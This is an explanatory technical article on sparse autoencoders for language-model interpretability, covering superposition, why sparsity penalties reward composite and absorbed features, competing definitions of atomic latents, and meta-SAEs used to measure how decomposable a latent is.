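# Adversarial and decomposability penalties for more atomic sparse autoencoder features

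## Sparse autoencoders and what it means for a feature to be atomic

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, most often a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, where they try to explain what a model does from its internal computation. People can usually name a direction in the dictionary (for example, "references to Einstein") far more easily than a single neuron. But a direction with a clear name can still be a compound of simpler directions, and several groups have proposed training methods that discourage such compounds. One proposal trains the SAE against an adversary, a second autoencoder trained to break the SAE's directions down. Researchers call a direction "atomic"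 when it does not break down, but they use the word in at least four senses, and a direction can be atomic in one sense but not in another.

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation, and the layer adds its output to that vector. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tested the adversarial proposal on GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model whose activation vectors have 1,280 entries, and on Google's Gemma 2 9B, whose vectors have 3,584.

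A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French". Most SAE research assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of those directions:

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength on the current input. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

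A space with 1,280 dimensions has room for only 1,280 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents many more properties than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small networks that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little. The overlap has a price, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call interference. If all directions have length 1, a reading along the direction of feature 1 gives

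$$w_1 \cdot x = a_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} a_j \,(w_1 \cdot w_j)$$

and everything after $a_1$ is noise from other features. When only a few features are nonzero on any one input, the noise is mostly small and a nonlinear readout can cut it off. Shi and colleagues give the simplest case, two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers almost all the variance of both, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half unexplained. Superposition would also account for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. In large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, since such neurons can arise in other ways too.

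### The autoencoder and its sparsity rule

An SAE tries to undo the superposition. In the formulation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation into a long list $z$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, the learned unit of an SAE. The decoder multiplies each active latent's number by that latent's decoder direction, a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. "Feature" refers to a property in the model, which a latent may or may not capture.

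Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activations that are not sparse enough, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Some designs add the third term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

The natural choice for $S$ would be L0, the number of active latents, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. Early SAEs instead used the L1 norm, the sum of the activations. Training can lower this sum without increasing sparsity by making every activation smaller and every decoder direction longer, so designers usually fix the decoder directions at length 1. L1 also reduces activations that should be large, an effect called shrinkage. For a single latent whose correct value is $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda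 z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, which is too low by $\lambda/2$ however strongly the feature is present.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) removed the L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes by using a rule called TopK. For each input, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore sets L0 directly, but an easy token gets as many latents as a hard one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied the limit across a batch instead. Training keeps the $Bk$ largest activations from a batch of $B$ inputs, so the average is $k$ per input, but individual inputs can use more or fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, since otherwise the output for one token would depend on the other tokens in the batch. Levinson uses BatchTopK throughout. Two such SAEs with the same $k$ have the same average L0 in training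 by construction, so any harm from an extra penalty has to appear as worse reconstruction.

There are two common ways to measure reconstruction. Explained variance compares the error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

An explained variance of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Cross-entropy overhead measures how much the language model's prediction loss rises when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. Levinson's ordinary SAE on GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64, adds 0.087 nats to a loss of 3.47, an overhead of 2.5%. The two measures can diverge because a component too small to matter for explained variance may matter a good deal for predicting the next word.

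Bigger dictionaries reconstruct better: when Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 small, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 with size, while L0 rose only from 35 to 44. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error measures whether the bigger SAE's latents are any simpler.

### Monosemantic is not the same as atomic

A latent is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept, but a monosemantic latent is not necessarily atomic, meaning a basic unit of the model's computation. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* illustrates this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model has one direction for each of four colours and one for each of three shapes. A latent that fires only on red triangles is monosemantic, but it is not atomic because adding the "red" and "triangle" directions gives the same result. Sufficiently wide SAEs on toy models do learn a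 "red triangle" latent, because one active latent is sparser than two.

Three terms describe how latents and features come to mismatch in this way.

In feature splitting, one latent of a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as plain characters) that split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

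Feature absorption happens when a specific latent takes over part of a general feature, so the general latent doesn't fire on some inputs where it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a "starts with S" latent that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word supplied the "starts with S" direction instead.

Feature composition happens when independent features merge into one latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with a large SAE that has a latent for "blue square", while a smaller one has separate latents for "blue" and "square".

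Absorption requires a hierarchy in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one, while composition requires only that two features sometimes occur together. Splitting can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found a "starts with L" feature split into one for uppercase and one for lowercase, and either the single feature or the split pair might be more useful, depending on the purpose.

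The interest in atomic latents comes mostly from three uses of SAEs. The first is steering, where a researcher changes a model's behaviour by turning a latent up or down. Levinson points out that steering with a latent that mixes two concepts changes both. Bart and colleagues showed this in a small example on GPT-2 small. Swapping the Tokyo latent for the Paris latent amounts to replacing the whole city, whereas finer directions let them give Tokyo the French language and the euro but leave it in Japan. The second use is detection. Monitoring a model for deception or bias requires a latent that fires every time the concept appears. The "starts with S" latent had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.81 and looked right on inspection, yet it failed to fire on "short". The third use is circuit analysis, which traces a behaviour through a graph of interacting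 latents. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to make these graphs harder to describe, because a general feature then acts through many specific latents as well as its own.

### Four definitions of atomic

In the adversarial proposal, a latent is atomic if no small set of reusable directions can reconstruct its decoder direction. The test is how well a few directions from a smaller dictionary, one with far fewer directions than the SAE has latents, can approximate the decoder direction. If even the best approximation has a large error, the latent is atomic. Leask et al. and Levinson both obtain the smaller dictionary by training a second SAE, the meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Whether a latent counts as atomic therefore depends on the size of the smaller dictionary and on how many directions each approximation may use.

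Under another definition, based on geometry, a latent is atomic if its decoder direction is nearly perpendicular to all the others. Researchers usually measure this by taking each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent and averaging over the dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a high average as a sign of composition, and *C²R* (2026) treats a low one as evidence of atomic latents.

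Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, formalize the geometric idea by requiring atoms to be almost perpendicular and to reconstruct the activations with only a few active at once. If at most $K$ atoms are active and no two have a similarity above $\mu$, then $\mu < 1/(2K-1)$ guarantees that each activation has only one decomposition into $K$ or fewer atoms. This bound is demanding, since $K = 64$ requires similarities below 0.008. Hu and colleagues also point out that stretching the activation space and adjusting the model's output weights to compensate changes ordinary cosine similarities but leaves the predictions exactly the same. They therefore measure angles with an inner product that corrects for the overall spread of the activations. With this inner product, they report atoms that explain 99.9% of the variance, although only for activations from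 about 20,000 named entities, a much narrower dataset than the web text on which most SAEs train.

A statistical definition looks at when latents fire and ignores where they point. Two latents are independent if they fire together exactly as often as chance predicts, and the phi coefficient measures the departure from chance:

$$\varphi = \frac{N_{11}\,n - N_i N_j}{\sqrt{N_i (n - N_i)\, N_j (n - N_j)}}$$

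Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of tokens on which each latent fires, and $N_{11}$ is the number on which both fire. If two independent latents each fire on 100 of 1,000 tokens, they are expected to fire together on 10, and $\varphi$ is 0 at that number. If they fire together on 40, $\varphi$ is 0.33. Levinson uses the average size of $\varphi$ over all pairs as the main test of atomicity.

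*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a basic unit is a single direction and allows a feature to fill a plane or a larger subspace. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, such that either the parts are statistically independent, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or their joint distribution is a mixture of two pieces that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and "breed of dog", where exactly one option applies at a time, is an example of a mixture. A feature that no rotation and shift can divide in either of these ways is irreducible.

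Engels and colleagues' best-known candidate for an irreducible feature is the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent in calendar order around a circle. Neither axis of the plane is meaningful alone, because a position on one axis leaves only two possible values on the other. Engels and colleagues changed how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions like "Two days from Monday is" by moving the representation around the circle. In early layers, this had almost as much effect as replacing the whole layer. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, however, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. Adding a clock time to the prompt shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as a clock time did. These results weaken the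 case for irreducibility as well as for a continuous ring. On a strict reading of the definition, seven exact points are a mixture, and therefore reducible, because a line through any two of them captures two sevenths of the probability. Real activations scatter around the points, so reducibility becomes a matter of degree, and Engels and colleagues concede that their practical scores leave room for judgement.

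### Where the definitions disagree

The coloured shapes are enough to contrast the definitions. Suppose every picture shows one shape in one colour, all twelve combinations are equally common, and the seven underlying directions are perpendicular. One SAE has a latent for each colour and each shape, and another has a latent for each combination.

| | Seven latents (colours and shapes) | Twelve latents (combinations) |
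|---|---|---|
| Latents active per picture (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Can a smaller dictionary rebuild them exactly? | No | Yes, from seven directions, two at a time |
| Average highest cosine similarity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average size of $\varphi$ | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Reconstruction, geometry and the test of Engels and colleagues all favour the seven simple latents; the test separates colour from shape because they are independent. The phi coefficient favours the twelve compounds. "Red" and "green" each fire often but never together, which counts as strong dependence, while two rare combinations that never occur together depart less from chance. Levinson argues that in a real dictionary the average phi reflects many weakly related pairs and should fall as latents become purer. That may be right, but a lower average would not be enough to prove it.

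The days of the week show a different conflict between criteria for atomicity. An SAE could represent them with seven latents, one per day, whose decoder directions are evenly spaced around a circle. Three directions in the same plane, 120 degrees apart, can reconstruct each of the seven exactly, using two at a time, and neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The day latents are therefore compounds by both reconstruction and geometry. But if the plane is irreducible, the three directions are no more basic than the seven, and a penalty on latents that are easy to reconstruct would push the SAE away from a structure that has no simpler parts.

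## Why the sparsity objective rewards composite features

A composite latent often lowers the sparsity penalty in the standard SAE loss without adding reconstruction error. Composite latents can therefore be part of the solution that minimises the loss, in which case longer training or a better optimiser would not remove them.

### Composition: colours and shapes

We can return to the coloured shapes, now with the three colours and three shapes that Leask and colleagues use. Suppose the six colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and that colour and shape always have strength 1. An SAE with six latents, one per colour or shape, needs two of them for a blue square, each with an activation of 1. An SAE with nine latents, one per combination, needs only one. That latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, is (blue + square)/√2, so its activation is √2.

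| | Six simple latents | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| L0 per picture | 2 | 1 |
| L1 per picture | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of squared length lost under TopK with $k = 1$ | 50% | 0% |

Any penalty on L0 or L1 favours the nine colour-shape combinations. Under TopK with $k = 1$, the six simple latents can represent either the colour or the shape but not both, so the combinations reconstruct the input better.

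Composition depends on having enough latents. Adding three sizes to the pictures raises the number of simple latents from six to nine and raises the number of combinations from nine to 27.

Combining features also lowers the loss most when their strengths stay in a fixed ratio, because one latent can only write one direction. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently around 1 with standard deviation $s$, a combined latent leaves an average squared error of $s^2$ but reduces the L1 penalty by $(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda$, or about $0.59\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined latent has the lower total loss until $s$ reaches about 0.24.

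Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that L1 can favour common combinations even when the dictionary has no latents to spare. In Till's example there are three features and three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE could give each feature its own latent, or it could ignore feature 3 and use the third latent for the combination of 1 and 2. Say the combination occurs on a fraction $p_{12}$ of inputs and feature 3 on a fraction $p_3$. Leaving shrinkage aside, the second option is cheaper when

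$$(2 - \sqrt{2})\,\lambda\, p_{12} > (1 - \lambda)\, p_3$$

The left side is the reduction in the L1 penalty, and the right side is the error from ignoring feature 3 minus the L1 penalty for representing it. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a combination that occurs on 10% of inputs, the SAE gets a lower loss by ignoring feature 3 if that feature occurs on fewer than about 0.65% of inputs.

Till explains feature splitting in the same way. Researchers at Anthropic had found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose in an SAE with 512 latents, and in one with 16,384 latents they found a latent for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. The researchers suggested that wider SAEs were converging on finer features of the model. Till proposes instead that the model has a feature for "the" and features for the topics, and that a wider SAE has room for more combinations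 of them.

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on a small network with two pairs of mutually exclusive features. Their SAEs learned combinations at nearly every learning rate and L1 strength, sometimes even when 75% of inputs contained only one feature. But the experiment is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the network stored each pair as opposite directions in a plane. Commenters pointed out, and Anders agreed, that the data then vary most along the diagonals, which are the combinations. Second, two pairs is the only case where combinations need no extra latents, since there are four features and four combinations.

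Better evidence comes from a real language model, GPT-2 small. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs trained on it into smaller ones. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller SAE added new information and raised L0. When a group of latents resembled existing ones (a cosine similarity above 0.7), the researchers replaced the old latents with the new ones. On average, these swaps lowered L0 and improved reconstruction. Some of the new latents resembled several old ones, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

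### Absorption: parents and children

Absorption can occur even without a wider dictionary. In a hypothetical example, the parent feature "starts with S" has direction $P$ and the child feature "is the word *short*" has direction $C$, where $P$ and $C$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. Two latents can represent these features in two ways.

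| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | none active | none active |
| Parent only | 20% | $P$ at 1 | $P$ at 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | $P$ at 1, $C$ at 1 | $(P+C)/\sqrt{2}$ at $\sqrt{2}$ |
| **Average L0** | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **Average L1** | | 0.300 | 0.271 |

Both versions reconstruct every input exactly. Absorption cuts L1 from 2 to √2 on child inputs, which lowers the average L1 per input by $0.05 \times (2 - \sqrt{2}) \approx 0.029$. But the parent latent no longer fires on a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent.

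The trick fails if the child can occur alone, because $P$ and $(P+C)/\sqrt{2}$ cannot produce $C$ with non-negative activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares this to a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would also need a word for "no sidewalk", and would save nothing over separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

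Gradient descent can reach absorption in small steps. Suppose the child latent takes over a share $\alpha$ of the parent's contribution. If the parent has strength $z_1$ and the child $z_2$, L1 on child inputs becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,z_1 + \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

This is less than $z_1 + z_2$ for every $\alpha$ above 0, because the longest side of a right triangle is shorter than the other two together. It also keeps falling as $\alpha$ rises to 1, so there is no minimum at partial absorption. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to prove its Lemma 4.1, that L1 and TopK both favour splitting and absorption over separate latents. For TopK, the proof counts active latents. The count drops from two to one only at $\alpha = 1$, so partial absorption has no benefit under TopK. The paper then proposes a penalty on similar latents that fire together.

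The lemma assumes two perpendicular directions and equally good reconstruction with and without absorption. The second assumption is strong because the absorbing latent has a fixed direction. At full absorption, it can reconstruct all child inputs exactly only if parent and child always appear in the same proportion.

Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the decoder directions at length 1, so in their version L1 on child inputs falls from 2 to 1. They also checked that real training finds the absorbing solution. They generated data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one occurring on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million samples. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the same training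 procedure produced the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

In a variation, the parent's strength differed slightly between inputs, and absorption was partial. With parent and child both at strength 1, the parent latent fired at only 0.22. With the parent at 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. The child latent included a fixed amount of the parent direction, about 0.78, and the parent latent supplied any remainder. Weaker absorption also appeared when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time.

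Chanin and colleagues also found absorption with BatchTopK, in a model with 12 features and $k = 2$. Their firing rates imply an average of 2.14 features per input, slightly more than $k$ allows. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The experiment therefore shows absorption under a tight limit on L0, but not what would happen under a looser one.

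Absorption relies on a mismatch between encoder and decoder. The parent latent's encoder must subtract $C$ to keep the latent off on child inputs, while its decoder writes $P$ alone. Tying the encoder and decoder weights rules this out, and in the four-feature toy model the SAE then learns the parent and child separately. Tied weights also prevented absorption with ten features in nine dimensions, although reconstruction was no longer perfect. Those experiments did not include a language model, where the overlap between features is far more complicated.

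### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. They had the model name the first letter of a word, a task with easily checked answers, and gave it examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect words starting with that letter, and compared the probe with the SAE latent closest to it.

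No SAE matched the probes. At low L0, the first-letter latents tended to give few false alarms but miss many words, and at high L0 the pattern reversed.

The main "starts with S" latent misses the word "short", and this example shows how such misses arise. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information inside the "short" latent, which the similarity score alone could not show.

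To measure how common this is, they took words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter fired. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and had a much larger effect on the answer than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

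The absorption rate was higher in sparser SAEs, as the calculation above predicts, and in wider ones. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has by then moved the first-letter information to another token. First letters are an unusually clean hierarchy, so the rates may not carry over to concepts such as deception.

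### Why an optimal dictionary cannot keep a hierarchy

Lower loss in a two-latent example does not prove that a full dictionary would behave the same way. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, approaches the problem from the other end and asks which relations between latents can survive at any local optimum of the L1 loss. For two latents $i$ and $j$, Dorrell's condition amounts to

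$$-\cos\theta_{ij} \in \left[\min\left(\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j} - 1\right),\ \max\left(\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j} - 1\right)\right] \quad \text{over inputs where } z_i = 0$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two decoder directions and $\bar z_j$ is the average activation of latent $j$ over all inputs. If a pair breaks the condition, some small change to the activations lowers the loss.

Let $i$ be the parent and $j$ the child from the example above. Whenever the parent is off, the child is off too, so the interval shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two directions identical, so perpendicular directions, whose cosine is 0, fail it. With absorption, the child latent fires only when the parent latent is off, and the interval runs from −1 to 19. The two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71, and the condition holds because −0.71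 lies inside the interval. It also holds when $i$ is the child and $j$ the parent.

So strictly nested latents are unstable unless their directions are perfectly aligned. Splitting and absorption both restore stability by replacing the hierarchy with latents that never fire together. Leaving the child out of the dictionary does not keep the parent latent pure. Dorrell shows that if an optimal dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, the "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction.

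Making the dictionary wider does not stop the splitting. If two latents fire on one datapoint, a single new latent pointing at that datapoint can replace them with a lower L1 penalty. With enough latents, a dictionary with one latent per datapoint is therefore a global optimum, although it would explain nothing about the model despite being perfectly sparse.

Dorrell's analysis assumes an L1 penalty, decoder directions of length 1, non-negative activations and an ideal encoder that finds the best activations for every input. A real encoder has only one layer and often cannot find them. The conditions Dorrell derives are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

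Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. This fits the theory, but the test is lenient. A rare latent has a tiny average activation, so one token on which the child fires without the parent is usually enough for a pair to pass. The result rules out strict hierarchies in the training data but is little evidence against near-hierarchies.

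### Could better training or a different SAE size avoid composites?

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) describe composites as closer to a training failure. They show that when the dictionary is large enough, recovering the true features gives a reconstruction loss close to zero, and they explain absorption as a spurious minimum where training gets stuck. In their simplest example, one latent responds to two unrelated features and a second latent is dead. The gradient is zero even though the loss is well above its lowest value. If this were the whole explanation, a better training procedure could fix the problem without changing the loss.

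But their analysis has no explicit sparsity penalty, so it leaves out the incentive that matters here. It also assumes features so rare that inputs with a single active feature determine the loss, so a child that always occurs with its parent has no weight in that approximation. Tang and colleagues also find that many other solutions reach zero loss without recovering any true feature, so reconstruction alone cannot identify the atomic dictionary. Training probably does get stuck sometimes, but the toy experiments and Dorrell's conditions suggest that composites would remain even if it never did.

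Peng and colleagues pose a more serious challenge. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of atomic features, and those features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents per input. The theorem doesn't apply to the colour and shape example because the feature strengths there never vary. Their extension of the theory to hierarchies predicts that a parent latent may disappear as an SAE grows but should return in a still larger one, provided that the limit on active latents is close to the true number of features per input.

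They tested this on two text-embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. For three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases the parent features did disappear and then reappear.

These results count against the view that larger SAEs only become more fragmented. They are harder to reconcile with Gemma Scope, where the wider SAEs had more absorption, but Chanin and colleagues compared only two widths and Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts. Setting the sparsity is a bigger difficulty because nobody knows the true number of features in a language model's activation. Training still rewards absorption as long as an SAE leaves some reconstruction error, because the SAE can use any latent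 that absorption frees to reduce that error.

Setting the sparsity penalty too high causes a different failure. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a family of related features, such as fruits, with $k$ members active at once. Coding each member separately costs $k\lambda$ under an L0 penalty. Coding only what they share costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ now stands for the size of each member's distinctive part. The shared latent is cheaper when

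$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three active members and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Zhang calls this absorption as well, but here the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear, which is the reverse of what happened to "short".

### What atomic latents cost

A penalty that keeps parent and child separate removes the sparsity gained from absorption. In the example, this adds 0.05 active latents per input for one pair of features. The increase can be substantial across a whole dictionary. If ten of the 64 latents active on a typical token are compounds of two parts each, replacing them with their parts raises L0 to 74. An SAE with L0 fixed at 64 must instead drop ten other latents, which increases reconstruction error.

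The SAE may offset part of that error. Six simple latents can represent all nine combinations, so it can use the other three for rare features of the kind Till expected it to miss. How much this helps depends on how many such features there are and how much they matter to the model's predictions.

A compound lowers the sparsity loss more when its parts occur together more often, but a penalty on decoder directions that treats all latents alike is the same for rare and common compounds. A mild penalty would therefore remove mostly rare compounds, and removing the common ones would take a stronger penalty that worsens reconstruction more.

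## Measuring decomposability with a second autoencoder

A training method that penalises compound latents needs to measure how compound a latent is. The adversarial proposal does this with a meta-SAE, a small autoencoder trained to reconstruct another SAE's decoder directions. Leask and colleagues used the meta-SAE as a diagnostic for finished SAEs, and Levinson later ran it during training.

### How a meta-SAE works

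Training a meta-SAE requires no text. Leask and colleagues started from an SAE with 49,152 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Its decoder directions, each a vector of 768 numbers, were the training data. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents of its own, the meta-latents, and uses BatchTopK to keep an average of four active per decoder direction. It approximates the decoder direction $d_i$ as

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{2304} m_{ij}\,u_j$$

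where $u_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $m_{ij}$ is its activation (usually zero) and $b$ is a constant vector. Because 49,152 examples is a tiny dataset for an SAE, the researchers went through it 2,000 times.

The method depends on the meta-SAE having a small dictionary, because with 49,152 meta-latents it could copy every decoder direction. It has only 2,304, so each meta-latent has to help reconstruct about 85 decoder directions on average, and training favours directions that many latents share.

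The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. To test whether the meta-latents were meaningful, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write an explanation of each latent and each meta-latent. They then gave it the explanations of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's explanation out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers came from random latents, so a meta-latent explained as "sports" would usually be enough to identify a rugby latent. The test shows that meta-latents group related latents, but not that they are the parts of those latents.

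### Einstein and the smaller SAEs

The best-known decomposition is of a latent for references to Einstein. Bart and colleagues compared the meta-latents in this decomposition with the most similar latents in an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE.

| Meta-latents for Einstein | Activation | Nearest latents in an SAE with 3,072 latents | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Economics, mathematics or physics | 0.39 |
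| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

The list leaves out much of the Einstein latent, even though it looks convincing. If the six meta-latents were perpendicular, they would account for about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction, based on their squared activations. Other decompositions are less tidy. The rugby latent includes sports, Ireland and words starting with R, while a latent for democratic principles breaks down into emotions, cultural identity, personal development and regulation. Bart and colleagues call their examples "slightly cherry-picked".

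Meta-latents often have a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.7) in the SAE with 3,072 latents, but less often in the SAE that the meta-SAE was meant to decompose. When Bart and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest latent from four smaller SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. They suspect that a sparse regression on a small SAE's latents would serve a similar purpose. However, the two methods mostly link different latents. Bart and colleagues connected latents that shared a meta-latent, then built a second network of equal size by connecting latents that resembled the same small-SAE latent. Only about 29% of the connections appeared in both.

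Leask and colleagues examined the relation between large and small SAEs more directly by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 were novel, with no close match in an SAE half the size. Adding the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

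Inserting a latent that already had a close counterpart usually made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Small SAEs therefore miss information, and large SAEs also repackage information that small ones already capture. The meta-SAE tests for this repackaging.

For example, Bart and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on the decoder directions of eight SAEs together. A latent for "talk" in the SAE with 24,576 latents used a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, it had split into seven latents, most of which combined that meta-latent with others, such as those for verbs used as nouns or for "let's".

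### What a good reconstruction proves

A reader of the post by Bart and colleagues objected that a somewhat lossy meta-SAE might fit even an ideal dictionary, as long as it could ignore some rare properties with little penalty. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project with Lee Sharkey, replied that the latents of an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. He was unsure whether such a dictionary was possible or even desirable.

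The numbers support Nanda if "no structure" means random directions. Bart and colleagues included random meta-latent directions as a baseline. By a rough estimate, the best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions account for only about 5% of the squared length of another random direction. Training the meta-SAE could raise this somewhat, but one with 2,304 directions is too small to memorise 49,152. A figure of 55% therefore means that the decoder directions share a great deal of structure.

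But shared structure need not come from composition. Suppose $n$ latents all have the same cosine similarity $c$ with one another. A single meta-latent pointing along their average explains a share

$$c + \frac{1-c}{n}$$

of each one's squared length. For 85 latents with a similarity of 0.5, that is 51%. The calculation is the same whether the average direction is a feature that the model uses or a by-product of related features lying close together. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the positions of feature directions carry information that superposition does not explain, such as the circular order of the days. If so, even a perfect dictionary could have structure for a meta-SAE to find, and Nanda's reply would not cover it.

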